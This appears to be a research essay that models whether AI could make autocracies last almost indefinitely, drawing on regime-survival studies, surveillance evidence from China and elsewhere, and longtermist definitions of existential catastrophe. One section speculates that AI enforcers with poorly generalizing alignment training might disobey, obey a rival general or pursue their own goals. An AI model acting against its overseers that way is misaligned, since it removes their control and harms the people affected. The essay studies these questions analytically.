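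There are some reasons to expect the risk of collapse to stay above a minimum level as a regime ages. A flaw in a regime's software might be as likely in its thousandth year as in its tenth. The ruler of a single country would also have to keep up with rivals, unless defenders gained the permanent advantage that MacAskill considers possible.

Historical evidence gives little support to the idea that a state's risk of collapse keeps falling for centuries. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) describes an analysis of 324 premodern states over five millennia, led by Marten Scheffer of Wageningen University. The risk that a state would end rose steeply over its first two centuries and then leveled off. Because the risk didn't keep climbing, as it does in humans, whose risk of death doubles every six or seven years, a few states lasted far longer than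 the rest. But the old states were no safer than the young ones, which doesn't fit lock-in escape velocity.

*Cliophysics*, a study of how long African political systems last, found that the risk of a system ending followed a U-shape over time in some countries. New systems faced unrest, then the risk leveled off as governments satisfied, absorbed or abandoned their opponents. The risk rose again as systems aged and lost legitimacy. More than 70 percent of the countries with this pattern had serious or extreme state fragility, so the pattern may describe weak states better than strong ones.

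Neither study measures the collapse chance in the two-rate model, because a premodern state could end through conquest by another autocracy and a political system can change without becoming open. Both studies also concern governments whose officials aged and died. They show that an early fall in risk need not continue, but they cannot rule out that it would last longer under AI.

Ord warns that an infinite mean depends entirely on lifetimes far longer than any in the data, and that some unfamiliar event could cut them short. The effect on the mix of autocracies and open societies would depend on the kind of event. A disaster that ended civilization, for example, would end every autocracy without turning any of them into an open society.

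### When autocracies differ from one another

Autocracies could also have very different chances of collapse from the start. Suppose that 10 percent of new autocracies are of a durable kind that lasts 100,000 years on average, while the other 90 percent last 50. The mean lifetime of a new autocracy is then:

0.1 × 100,000 + 0.9 × 50 = 10,045 years

If open societies last 337 years, averaging the lifetimes of autocracies gives a long-run autocratic share of about 97 percent. Averaging their chances of collapse instead gives about 1.8 percent a year for new autocracies, and putting this into b/(b + c) gives an autocratic share of 14 percent.

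The average chance of collapse is misleading because fragile autocracies soon disappear while durable ones accumulate. At the balance point, more than 99 percent of existing autocracies are durable, although nine out of ten new ones are fragile. The settling time is about 3,700 years because only one backsliding country in ten becomes a durable autocracy. For the first few decades, an observer would mostly see autocracies falling quickly and might conclude that the world would end up mostly open.

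This process can also make regimes appear to strengthen with age. In the example, each autocracy's risk stays constant, but the average risk among survivors falls from 1.8 percent a year at the start to 1.1 percent after 100 years and 0.3 percent after 200. Ord describes this as winnowing, since the survivors were more robust all along. If the lifetimes are the same, the long-run mix is the same whether regimes strengthen or are winnowed. But if regimes really strengthen, an early challenge may succeed where a later one would fail, while a regime that was durable from the beginning is just as hard to topple early on.

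Extreme differences in risk can also make the mean lifetime infinite. Ord shows that if constant yearly risks are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the chance that a randomly chosen member survives to a given age eventually halves each time that age doubles, which is the threshold pattern. This requires some risks to be arbitrarily close to zero, so a minimum risk above zero rules it out here as well.

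The 97 percent result assumes that every new autocracy has the same 10 percent chance of being durable, whichever country it arises in. If durable autocracies could arise only in a fixed tenth of countries, perhaps those with the most advanced technology, those countries would nearly always be autocratic and the rest would be autocratic about 13 percent of the time. The share of all countries that are autocratic would then settle at about 22 percent.

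Being uncertain about a collapse chance that all autocracies share is different from expecting that chance to vary among them. If there is an even chance that all autocracies last 84 years or that all last 10,000, the world will settle at either 20 percent or 97 percent autocratic, and the expected share is 58 percent. If instead half of new autocracies lasted 84 years and half lasted 10,000, the world would settle at 94 percent.

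### A model with falling risks and a lasting mix

*Dynamics of Political Systems* (Buchheim and Ulbricht, 2018) shows that risks can fall with age and still produce a stable mix. It covers regimes in 155 countries between 1946 and 2010, and defines a regime by the group that held power. Revolts, including coups, were about three times as likely to overthrow a new regime as one more than 10 years old, which agrees with Randahl's evidence that new regimes are the most fragile. New regimes were also about six times as likely to make democratic reforms.

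Their model attributes the decline to people's beliefs about a regime's strength. Part of the population, the insiders, holds political power. In each period the insiders learn how vulnerable the regime is and can share power with some outsiders. The remaining outsiders don't know how vulnerable it is, so they estimate this from past events and decide whether to revolt. A revolt is more likely to succeed if the regime is vulnerable and if many people take part.

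Outsiders take each quiet year as a sign that the regime is strong, so fewer of them are willing to revolt and insiders have less reason to offer reforms. The regime becomes safer even if its actual strength has not changed.

Small reforms backfire in the model because they reveal weakness and encourage those left out. Insiders therefore either hold on to power or share it widely. Successful revolts tend to involve few people, since a regime facing a large revolt would usually have made concessions first. As a result, reforms mostly produce democracies, while revolts mostly produce new autocracies.

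The long-run distribution of regimes has two peaks. The model places 47 percent of regimes in the most autocratic quarter of the Polity scale and the same share in the most democratic quarter, compared with 42 percent each in the data. It predicts 2.82 revolts for every reform, against 2.85 in the data. The model fits less well for young regimes, which face twice the average risk of revolt in the model but three times the average in the data.

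This fit is weaker evidence for a lasting mix than it may seem. Buchheim and Ulbricht chose the model's parameters partly to reproduce the observed shares at the two extremes, so the two peaks are not an independent prediction. They also built the model so that a regime's vulnerability can always change, which means no autocracy in it is ever permanently safe.

In their worked example, an autocracy's risk of revolt levels off at just under 1 percent per period, while its chance of reform falls to zero. A mature autocracy therefore rarely becomes a democracy directly. A revolt first replaces it with another autocracy, which outsiders see as vulnerable, and the new rulers may then reform to prevent the next revolt. The chance of reform two periods after such a revolt is 1.5 percent in the example. Revolts that only change the ruler do not count as collapses in the two-rate model, but here they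 reset the regime's age. If AI prevented those revolts, it would also remove most of the pressure for reform.

In the model, only a democracy that includes everyone can be permanent, because nobody is left outside to revolt. Such democracies would eventually appear and last forever if 1 percent more participants raised a revolt's chance of success by 0.5 percent or less. Buchheim and Ulbricht estimate the figure at 0.57 percent, just above that limit, so even the most inclusive democracies in their model can fall.

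### Open societies also become more secure

New democracies are fragile too. In Buchheim and Ulbricht's simulations, more than 80 percent of democracies that initially include 75 to 85 percent of the population are overthrown by revolts within 25 periods, compared with 12 percent of those that initially include more than 95 percent. The political scientist Milan Svolik had already documented in 2008 that the risk to democracies falls as they age.

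If open societies strengthen as quickly as autocracies, the ratchet no longer moves the world toward autocracy. Suppose both kinds of regime face a 5 percent risk per stage. Both then have infinite mean lifetimes, and across many independent countries the share of each kind approaches one half, while changes of regime become ever rarer. If the risk also halves at each stage for both, most countries keep the kind of regime they started with. Starting from today's 51 percent autocratic share, with every regime at its first stage, the world would end up about 51 percent autocratic.

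Open societies may not become safer from every threat as they age, though. In *Which Democracies Will Last?*, Svolik (2014) found a point in a democracy's life at which the risk of a military coup falls sharply and stays low, but found no such point for takeovers by elected leaders. If the risk of such a takeover stayed at 0.1 percent a year, open societies would last at most 1,000 years on average, however safe they were from their armies. Autocracies with a 5 percent risk per stage and no minimum risk would then still take over nearly every country.

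## What is known about how AI changes the two rates

If open societies last 337 years on average, autocracies would need a collapse rate of about 1 in 10,000 a year to make up 97 percent of countries. That is far below any rate on record. Researchers have begun to measure how AI affects protest and repression, but they have little data on whether it makes regimes last longer.

### How often autocracies have fallen

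*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) identifies 280 autocratic regimes that held power between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. By its definition, a regime lasts as long as the same group supplies the leaders under the same basic rules. Egypt's regime therefore survived the assassination of Anwar Sadat when Hosni Mubarak, an officer from Sadat's inner circle, took over.

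The 280 regimes ruled for a combined 4,587 years, and 226 of them had fallen by 2010, so about 4.9 percent fell in an average year. More than half of these falls led to another autocracy, so they do not count toward c. If 45 percent led to democracy, c was about 2.2 percent a year. Unbroken periods of autocratic rule, which may include several regimes in a row, had a median length of 23 or 28 years, depending on the data set. If their chance of ending was the same every year, c would be 2.5 to 3 percent.

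These figures are about twice the 1.2 percent in the worked example, which comes from a longer record and from countries that start at the most autocratic score. Depending on the starting figure, AI would have to reduce c by a factor of roughly 120 to 300 to bring it down to 1 in 10,000.

Some kinds of autocracy have been much more durable than others. About 13 percent of military regimes fell each year, more often to democracy than to another autocracy. Only about 2 percent of monarchies fell each year, and just two of the 12 that fell gave way to democracy, both in Nepal. That puts c for monarchies at about 0.3 percent a year. The estimate is very rough because it rests on two cases, but even this rate is some 30 times too high.

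The way a regime falls also affects whether democracy follows. Geddes and colleagues found that democracy followed fewer than one in five regimes that fell to coups, uprisings or other force, but nearly three-quarters of those that ended when they lost an election or insiders changed the rules. These proportions imply that about three-quarters of all transitions to democracy came without force. If AI prevented every coup and uprising and changed nothing else, c would fall by only about a quarter. In practice it would probably fall further, because rulers who no longer feared a revolt would have less reason to share power, as in Buchheim and Ulbricht's model.

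### Digital repression and regime survival

In *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) extended their earlier records to 2017 and looked for an effect of technology. They combined expert ratings of six practices, including internet filtering, social media monitoring and internet shutdowns, into a single index. Their sample contained 41 collapses between 2001 and 2017, a rate of 3.8 percent a year.

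Regimes that scored one unit higher on the digital repression index were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to collapse in a given year, a reduction of about a third. But when Frantz and colleagues followed the same regimes over time, an increase in digital repression made almost no difference to the risk of collapse, and the estimate was not statistically significant. The regimes that used digital repression heavily may already have been less likely to collapse. The difference between regimes also lost statistical significance when the researchers used two other common statistical methods.

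Suppose the larger estimate is right anyway, and each extra unit of digital repression cuts the risk of collapse by a third. Lowering the risk from 3.8 percent to 1 in 10,000 would then take about 14 units, but the data span only about four, from Liberia around 2000 to North Korea.

The effect on protest is clearer. When a regime's score rose by one unit, the chance of any anti-government protest in the following year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, from an average of 58 percent. Protest also causes a larger share of collapses than it used to. It brought down 16 percent of the regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000 and 23 percent of those that fell between 2001 and 2017. Over the same periods, the share that fell to coups dropped from about a third to 9 percent.

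Cambodia illustrates both the effect and the difficulty of measuring it. After a fraudulent election in 2013, the government temporarily blocked Facebook, closed internet cafes in one province and set up a "Cyber War Team" to watch for opposition online. Protests peaked at 36 in 2014 and fell to one by 2017. But the government also used brute force against the protesters, so we cannot credit technology alone for the decline. Frantz and colleagues found that regimes that increased digital repression typically also increased torture and political killings, probably because surveillance helped them identify targets.

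### Facial recognition in China

Most of the practices in that index do not require AI. The best evidence on AI itself comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which found that local police in China bought more facial-recognition systems in the three months after local unrest.

The places that buy the most systems also have the most unrest, which makes it hard to tell whether the systems work. Beraja and colleagues got around this problem by using weather conditions that make unrest more likely. These conditions occur both in places with many systems and in places with few, so the researchers could compare how much unrest followed in each.

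Weather of this kind led to less unrest where the police had bought more facial recognition. An increase in facial recognition of one standard deviation, a measure of the typical variation between places, cut the weather's effect on unrest by a quarter. A similar increase in both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras cut it by about half. Cameras alone did not reduce the effect, and neither did AI bought by other government departments, which suggests that richer or better-run local governments do not explain the result.

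But even a large effect on local unrest is small compared with the drop in collapse risk that the ratchet argument depends on. If AI halved the risk from every cause of collapse, an autocracy's mean lifetime would rise from 84 years to 168. Reaching 10,000 years would take about seven halvings. Beraja and colleagues also could not observe whether AI affected the regime's survival, because the Chinese Communist Party stayed in power throughout the period they studied. They do not claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability.

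However, the halvings could happen, because government spending on repression funded better technology. Two years after winning its first police contract in an area with unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. Companies with such contracts were also about three times as likely to begin exporting.

Exports matter because the ratchet argument requires c to fall in nearly every autocracy, not just in China. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites an estimate that 11 African governments have together spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance. This spending shows that governments expect the systems to be useful, but not whether they are. Félix, Duarte and colleagues note in *Political survival in autocracies in the AI era* that autocracies with more AI tend to have less unrest,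 but this correlation could also arise if well-funded governments that already faced little unrest bought more AI.

### How surveillance can mislead a ruler

Repression can spoil the information that AI learns from. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes a study of censorship in China that calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma." People who fear punishment hide their opinions, so an AI system learns little from their messages about what they really think. In the study's experiment, AI censored less accurately where past censorship and repression had been greater. Its accuracy fell further in times of crisis, when people began to speak openly, and more data did not easily solve the problem.

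A regime's tools would thus be least reliable when it needed them most. It can reduce the problem by allowing some criticism. Frantz and colleagues describe how the Chinese authorities often allow posts about local corruption, which help them monitor local officials.

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that better technology will not stop regimes from misidentifying threats. Suppose that ten people in a population of a million are real threats to the regime, and a system classifies 99 percent of people correctly. It will find about ten real threats and wrongly flag about 10,000 innocent people. If the police pursue them all, they will waste time and create new enemies. If the regime sets a stricter standard, it will miss more of its real opponents.

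But this arithmetic depends on the error rate. At 99.999 percent accuracy there would be only about ten false alarms, and AI could also do much of the checking that human analysts now do. Anastasopoulos and Lian give a better reason to doubt that accuracy will get that high: people respond to surveillance. Citizens invent new slang or leave their phones at home, so a system trained on last year's behavior becomes outdated. Local officials also report what their superiors want to hear.

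China's covid controls show how a system meant to keep order can provoke anger instead. A color code on each person's phone determined whether they could travel or enter public places. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from traveling to a protest. That November, people in several cities protested against lockdowns by holding up blank sheets of paper, and within weeks the government lifted most of the restrictions. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* likewise suggests that tools of control may be creating the discontent that governments use them to suppress.

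However, the Chinese case is weak evidence for a higher chance of collapse. The government gave up an unpopular policy, detained some of the protesters and stayed in power. An autocracy that makes this kind of concession in time may last longer than one that never does.

### Insiders and machine enforcers

Surveillance also has to lead to action. Iran installed AI-driven cameras to identify women who defied its dress code, but they did not prevent millions of people from joining an uprising in January 2026. The regime still had enough armed men willing to shoot, and Anastasopoulos and Lian report that it survived through extreme violence, using live ammunition and foreign militias, with a death toll that may have exceeded 30,000.

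Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that this dependence will continue, because a regime's enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey however much its rulers can see. The number of people involved may still shrink. East Germany had about one spy for every 66 citizens, which few dictatorships could afford. In the Chinese data, police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. But each remaining person would then matter more, because a smaller group could stop the whole system.

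Rivalry among these insiders threatens the ruler more than autocracy itself. Geddes and colleagues found that a change of leader in an autocracy brought down the regime only about 45 percent of the time and led to democracy less than a quarter of the time. An official who seized control of a dictator's AI systems would probably keep using them.

Replacing the remaining people with AI would make loyalty a technical problem. Laboratory findings in 2026 showed that alignment training often generalizes poorly, so an AI system that behaves as its developers intend in situations that resemble its training may behave differently in others. A disputed succession or an order to fire on a huge crowd is rare and hard to simulate, so a regime could not be sure how its machines would respond. It could rehearse such events far more often with AI than with soldiers, but the rehearsals would help only if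 they resembled the real events.

Copies of a single system would also tend to fail together. When some human soldiers refuse an order, others may still obey it, but identical machines in the same situation might all refuse. A regime could guard against this by using several different systems, but it would then have to keep each of them loyal.

Even if AI enforcers failed an autocracy, an open society might not replace it. The machines might obey a rival general or pursue their own goals. Unreliable enforcers are a reason to doubt that regimes will never fall, but they are much weaker evidence about how often elected governments would replace them.

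### The backsliding rate

There is even less evidence on how AI changes b. The main argument is historical. For most of the roughly 5,000 years since the first states, nearly all states were dictatorships, and democracy became common only in the last two centuries. If democracy spread because of conditions that AI will end, it may become less common again.

von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviewed research on what those conditions were. Governments needed citizens to serve in mass armies and pay for wars, and many offered the vote in return. Industrial economies needed educated workers, which gave those workers bargaining power. Economic growth often reduced inequality, so the rich had less to fear from voters who might tax them. Once democracies existed, they tended to have stronger economies, win more of their wars and make better use of information than autocracies.

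Automation could weaken each of these advantages. Drones could replace many soldiers, and AI could replace many workers. AI might also let a central government process the amount of information that overwhelmed Soviet planners. If the owners of AI became much richer than everyone else, they would lose more from redistribution and depend less on the people who wanted it.

Much of this argument is about c. Past rulers gave up power partly because they needed soldiers and workers, so if that need disappeared, today's autocracies would be less likely to open. Established democracies would not necessarily fall as fast as new ones stopped appearing. They already have elections and courts, and anyone who wants to abolish these has to overcome the people they protect.

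von Knebel's review also contains evidence on the other side. Economic growth makes democratic decline less likely to begin, and AI may increase growth. Studies disagree about whether AI will increase inequality, and about whether democracies are more innovative in the first place. Cheap autonomous weapons could spread to citizens as well as governments. von Knebel also acknowledges that modern democracy is too recent to provide much data. The China scholar Molly Roberts, speaking in a discussion published by Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, expects AI to resemble social media, which at times helped people organize and at times helped governments repress them.

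A higher b could not produce an almost entirely autocratic world unless c also fell. If autocracies still lasted 84 years on average, but open societies fell ten times as often and so lasted an average of only 34 years, the autocratic share would settle at 71 percent. For the share to reach 99 percent, open societies would have to last only about ten months on average.

Small changes in both rates can make a large difference. If AI doubled b and halved c, the autocratic share would rise from 20 percent to 50 percent. Existing evidence cannot rule out changes of that size, which could happen without autocracy becoming close to permanent.

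### How much evidence a tiny collapse chance would need

Suppose that AI-enforced autocracies become common and none of them gives way to an open society for many years. How low would c have to be? Call one autocracy surviving for one year a regime-year. If the yearly collapse chance is c, the chance of seeing no collapse in n regime-years is:

(1 − c)^n ≈ e^(−cn)

The chance of seeing no collapse falls to 5 percent when cn is about 3. If c were higher than 3/n, there would have been at least a 95 percent chance of seeing a collapse, so statisticians treat 3/n as the 95 percent upper bound on c when they have seen none.

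| Period without a single collapse into an open society | Regime-years | Upper bound on c |
|---|---|---|
| 20 autocracies for 10 years | 200 | 1 in 67 |
| 90 autocracies for 10 years | 900 | 1 in 300 |
| All the autocracies of 1946–2010, if none had opened | 4,587 | about 1 in 1,530 |
| 90 autocracies for about 330 years | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Twenty AI-enforced autocracies could therefore all survive for a decade without showing that AI had made any difference, because 1 in 67 is higher than the worked example's 1 in 84. Even if no autocracy had become a democracy since the Second World War, 65 years of data would not have been enough to support a collapse chance as low as 1 in 10,000.

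Evidence against such a low chance could arrive much sooner. If c were 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one of 90 autocracies would open within a decade would be about 9 percent, and the chance that two or more would open would be about 0.4 percent. Two openings in ten years would be strong evidence that c was higher, if the openings were independent of each other and both countries had really been AI-enforced autocracies.

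Dependence between countries makes the upper bound harder to lower. If the 90 autocracies formed ten blocs, they would provide only ten independent observations a year, and collecting 30,000 would take 3,000 years. Technology will change over that time, so the later observations would be of very different regimes from the earlier ones.

A regime can also go years without unrest and still be insecure, because citizens who fear surveillance may pretend to be loyal until many of them discover at once that others share their anger. Anyone who claims that c is 1 in 10,000 or less must therefore rely mainly on arguments about how AI works, such as those of Finnveden and colleagues, rather than on a record of survival.

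### Averaging over what is unknown

For now, we can only assign probabilities to the possible values of c. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI will make all autocracies last an average of a million years, and an 80 percent chance that they will still last an average of 84 years. In both cases, open societies last an average of 337 years.

Weighting the settled autocratic share for each lifetime by its probability gives the expected share:

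0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 99.97% ≈ 36%

Averaging the collapse chances before applying the formula underestimates the autocratic share. The average is about 0.95 percent a year, which implies a lifetime of 105 years and a share of only 24 percent. The estimate is too low because a million-year lifetime adds almost nothing to the average collapse chance, even though it would make nearly every country autocratic. Averaging the lifetimes is worse. It gives about 200,000 years and a share of 99.8 percent, close to what the share would be if the unlikely million-year lifetime were certain.

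The 36 percent is an average over two very different possible worlds, and a decade or so of observation could go far in showing which one we are in. If 40 AI-enforced autocracies lasted ten years and none became an open society, the probability of the million-year lifetime would rise from 20 percent to about 97 percent.

But that confidence comes from considering only two possibilities. Suppose the same person had started with a 20 percent chance of a million-year lifetime, a 20 percent chance of 1,000 years and a 60 percent chance of 84. After the same quiet decade, the chances would be about 59 percent for a million years, 40 percent for 1,000 and less than 2 percent for 84. The historical lifetime of 84 years would be nearly ruled out, but the world could still be heading for an autocratic share of either 75 percent, if autocracies last 1,000 years, or 99.97 percent, if they last a million.

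## Whether a mostly autocratic but changing world is an existential catastrophe

Some philosophers rank risks mainly by their effects on the very long-run future, because far more people may live then than are alive now. The most cautious estimate in Greaves and MacAskill's *The case for strong longtermism* (2021) is 100 trillion future people. On that estimate, reducing the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth as much as saving a million lives. Preventing near-total autocracy would deserve similar effort if it would destroy a similar share of the future's value. If its effects faded within a few centuries, it would still be a great evil, but on this view it would rank far below extinction.

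In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill expects what happens this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future will be, mostly through events other than extinction or an AI takeover. Many others who accept this way of ranking risks think instead that extinction is a special case and that the effects of almost everything else eventually fade.

### What it is worth to keep one country open

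In the two-rate model, the effect of saving a single open society does wash out. Suppose someone prevents a coup today. Compare that country with an identical one in which the coup succeeds. After t years, their chances of being an autocracy differ by e^(−(b + c)t). Adding up this difference over all future years gives the expected number of years of autocracy that the rescue avoids:

∫ e^(−(b + c)t) dt = 1/(b + c)

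This is the same settling time as before. The table compares it with the effect of permanently halving the backsliding rate, b, which makes open societies last 674 years on average instead of 337. Both columns are for one country that starts out open.

| Mean lifetime of an autocracy | Years of autocracy avoided by preventing one coup | Extra years of open government over a million years if b is halved |
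|---|---|---|
| 84 years | 67 | about 89,000 |
| 10,000 years | 326 | about 31,000 |
| Forever | 337 | 337 |

In the middle row, preventing an autocracy that would have lasted 10,000 years on average avoids only 326 years of autocratic rule, because the country would probably have become an autocracy later anyway.

Halving b, the yearly chance that an open society becomes an autocracy, does far more good, but only if autocracies can collapse. If they can't, making open societies more durable only delays permanent autocracy, and the lasting gains come from raising c, the yearly chance that an autocracy collapses. Raising c from zero to 1 in 10,000 would increase each country's open years from 337 to about 33,000 in a million.

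These gains require the new rates to last. If a later government repealed the safeguards that had halved b, the world would drift back toward its old mix.

Tarsney builds this kind of fading into a general formula for the value of trying to improve the far future. For a civilization that never leaves Earth, the expected value of an attempt is:

p × v × ∫ e^(−rt) dt

Here p is how much the attempt raises the probability of the better state, v is how much better that state is per year, and r is the yearly rate of nullifying events, which make the original difference irrelevant. For a single country's regime, r is b + c, so over a long future the formula gives p × v/(b + c).

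Tarsney compares spending $1 million on reducing extinction risk with spending it on public health. Under deliberately cautious assumptions, and with humanity confined to Earth, reducing extinction risk does more good only if r is below about 1.2 in 100 million a year. For a country's regime, r is far above that threshold, because it is at least b, which is about 0.3 percent a year at the historical rate. But the threshold depends heavily on p and v, and with more generous values Tarsney puts it at about 0.6 percent a year. He also suspects that the effects of institutional reforms fade faster than those of reducing extinction risk, because other people can undo a reform or achieve it later.

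### Tests of existential catastrophe

In the earlier example, autocracies last 10,000 years on average and open societies last 337, so at any time 97 percent of countries are autocratic and about six of 179 are open.

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*). In *The precipice* (2020), he explains that losing this potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures. These include extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers, and an "unrecoverable dystopia," in which civilization survives in a terrible form with little or no value.

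In the 97 percent world, every autocracy can fall, so no country is beyond recovery. But open societies disappear as fast as new ones arise, so the world as a whole never recovers. Whether it has lost its potential depends on whether anyone could still change the rates b and c. The model holds both fixed, but people in one of the six open societies might discover how to make open government more durable. If nobody ever could, the mix might be the bad set of futures.

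Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, discuss a similar difficulty. They imagine a totalitarian regime that controls the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escape. This seems to be an existential catastrophe, because the reasons for avoiding it are the same as for other existential catastrophes. But if humanity did escape, the loss would not have been permanent. They conclude that potential "isn't binary" and define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, the average value of possible futures weighted by their probabilities.

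By this definition, the regime's takeover is one catastrophe, and losing the remaining chance of escape would be another. A successful escape would be a "eucatastrophe," an event that greatly increases the expected value of the future. In the 97 percent world, escapes happen regularly but achieve much less, because each brings an expected gain of only about 326 years of open government in one country.

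An alternative is to judge the loss by what actually happens. Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that nobody could then be sure, just after an AI-assisted takeover of the world, that it was an existential catastrophe, because the dictatorship might be short-lived. Constant turnover removes most of this uncertainty, because over a million years, 179 countries whose regimes change independently would spend very close to 97 percent of their time as autocracies. The actual loss would therefore be close to the expected loss.

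A slow slide into autocracy raises another problem, because an existential catastrophe is supposed to be an event. If countries become autocracies one at a time over several centuries, there is no single takeover, and each country's change accounts for only a tiny part of the loss. The best candidate for the event is whatever made autocracies so durable, but that could itself be a long series of small improvements in surveillance and policing.

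Finnveden and colleagues ask instead whether uncertainty about the long-run future has shrunk. They reject an account of lock-in from Ord's book, which describes it as a situation where key aspects of the future are "almost impossible to change." Whether a situation fits that description depends on whose ability to change it counts, and the people in power may be able to change things but never want to. By Finnveden and colleagues' own definition, the 97 percent mix is locked in once its rates are settled. Before then, the long-run autocratic share might have been 20 percent or 97 percent. Afterward, if countries are independent of one another, there would be between 2 and 11 open societies over 95 percent of the time.

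But lock-in can be good or bad. Finnveden and colleagues would welcome locking in some basic human rights, and they count only some lock-ins as existential catastrophes. The 97 percent world also might not meet their stricter definition of global value lock-in, which requires all powerful actors to hold values from a much smaller set than once seemed possible. New autocrats who want quite different things could keep replacing the old ones.

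MacAskill prefers to ask whether an event has persistent, path-dependent effects. The event must be one that could easily have gone otherwise, and its effects must last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime and predictably change the expected value of the future. For example, he says that whether the United States or China becomes dominant after superintelligence could matter permanently, even if the winner's system of government later changed a great deal. In the two-rate model, a coup in one country fails this test because its effects fade, but an event that permanently fixed b and c could pass.

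Greaves and MacAskill propose a way to find actions whose effects do not fade over time. An earlier version of their paper, *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, defines an attractor state as a set of possible conditions that the world tends to stay in for an extremely long time once it enters. The 2021 version calls this a "persistent state." The world can keep changing within that set of conditions. "At least 90 percent of countries are autocracies" would qualify. In the 97 percent world, if countries change regime independently of one another, the autocratic share would drop below 90 percent only about once in a million years.

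The recipe also requires at least two such states that differ in value. The world must not yet have entered any of them, and people must be able to influence which one it enters. If the rates b and c are fixed, the world can settle into only one mix, so people have no choice to make. They do have a choice if they can still affect the rates, if open societies protect one another so well that a mostly open world and a mostly autocratic one can each sustain itself, or if a totally autocratic world could never open again.

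### How much value the mix would lose

Only the expected-value test measures how bad the 97 percent world is. Suppose a year of life has a value of 1 in an open society and w in an autocracy. If a share A of countries is autocratic and all countries have the same population, the average value of a year is 1 − A(1 − w). The table compares the 97 percent world with one that settles at the historical 20 percent.

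| Value of a year in an autocracy (w) | Average if 20% autocratic | Average if 97% autocratic | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 43% |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 96% |
| −0.5 | 0.70 | −0.45 | more than all of it |

On one reading, the future loses only part of its value under the mix, whereas it would lose all of it through extinction. The first two rows fit this reading. Greaves and MacAskill point out that an authoritarian leader might want a large, populous and long-lasting civilization, so there could be at least as many people as in an open world. If their lives were half as good, the loss would be enormous but well short of total.

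The reply is that the loss could easily be nearly total, or worse. Greaves counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it is about as bad as extinction or worse. If life in an autocracy has no value, the world that is 97 percent autocratic is almost as bad as extinction. If it has even slightly negative value, below about −0.03, the average falls below zero despite the few open societies.

No one knows what w would be. MacAskill thinks rulers with advanced technology could design people and AI systems to endorse the regime, so the rulers would not need to frighten them. Whether such contented subjects would have good lives is a moral question outside the model's scope. MacAskill also thinks the people most likely to become global dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, which would make extremely bad outcomes more likely.

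The table also relies on the assumption that value adds up year by year and country by country, which may not hold for moral progress. MacAskill argues that moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people have to defend their views against objections. Six open societies might be enough to keep such debate going for everyone, so they could be worth much more than 3 percent of the total. However, autocracies might ignore whatever the open societies learned.

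Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* examines a view it calls "Dichotomy," that the future will almost certainly have either close to zero value or some specific, very high value. If this is right, a lasting mix would probably have a value near one extreme, and an intermediate loss such as 43 percent would be very unlikely. Otherwise, intermediate losses could be among the most important things to prevent, and whether they counted as existential catastrophes would matter much less.

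### Decisions that a later collapse would not reverse

On the other reading, the lasting harm comes from what autocracies do while they are in power. Tarsney assumes in his formula that the difference between two histories stops affecting anything of value once a later event erases it. That assumption fails if a government makes an irreversible decision first. An autocracy that made such a decision could fall after a few decades and still shape the rest of the future.

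The allocation of space is the clearest example. MacAskill argues that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. The first to arrive might claim them, or governments might auction them to whoever was richest at the time. He thinks this could happen surprisingly soon after AI begins to speed up technological progress. Sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the galaxies beyond it, would probably take only as much energy as the sun puts out in minutes or hours. Finnveden and colleagues likewise suggest that if independent groups set out to colonize space in different directions, worldwide coordination might never again be possible.

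If countries received equal shares of space at a random moment in the 97 percent world, open societies would get about 3 percent of it on average. They would get nothing if every country were autocratic at that moment, even if total autocracy lasted only briefly. The chance of that is only about 0.3 percent with 179 independent countries, but it is 72 percent with ten independent blocs.

The date of the allocation would then matter more than the long-run mix. If it happened within a few decades, the autocratic share would still be close to today's 51 percent, and preventing a single coup could have permanent effects. If autocracies last 10,000 years on average, keeping a country open today raises its chance of being open in 50 years by 86 percentage points, compared with 48 points at historical rates. For an allocation 500 years away, the increase is 22 points if autocracies last 10,000 years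 on average and less than a tenth of a point at historical rates.

Owning a star system does not determine how its inhabitants will be governed. If settlements changed regimes at the same rates as countries on Earth, they would approach the same mix whoever had claimed them first. If settlements could fall into autocracy but never escape it, they would all eventually become autocratic, and the initial division between autocracies and open societies would only affect how long that took. That division would last only if both rates of regime change, b and c, fell almost to zero after settlement.

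This could happen. Distance and strong defenses would protect both autocratic and open settlements from foreign interference. A government with undisputed control of its own star system would also have much of the dominance there that Finnveden and colleagues assume when they argue that extreme stability is feasible. But defenders could lose their advantage, as they have on Earth, and MacAskill allows that owners might later trade star systems or give them away.

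Some irreversible decisions would not depend on space. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* gives the loss of species and coral reefs as examples of climate damage that people may never be able to repair. MacAskill suggests that people may one day be able to make their own beliefs unshakeable, and that social pressure could lead many to do so. A government that required this of its citizens might not need to stay in power for long for the effect to last. A ruler could also use a few secure decades to become much harder to remove, as in MacAskill's account of lock-in escape velocity.

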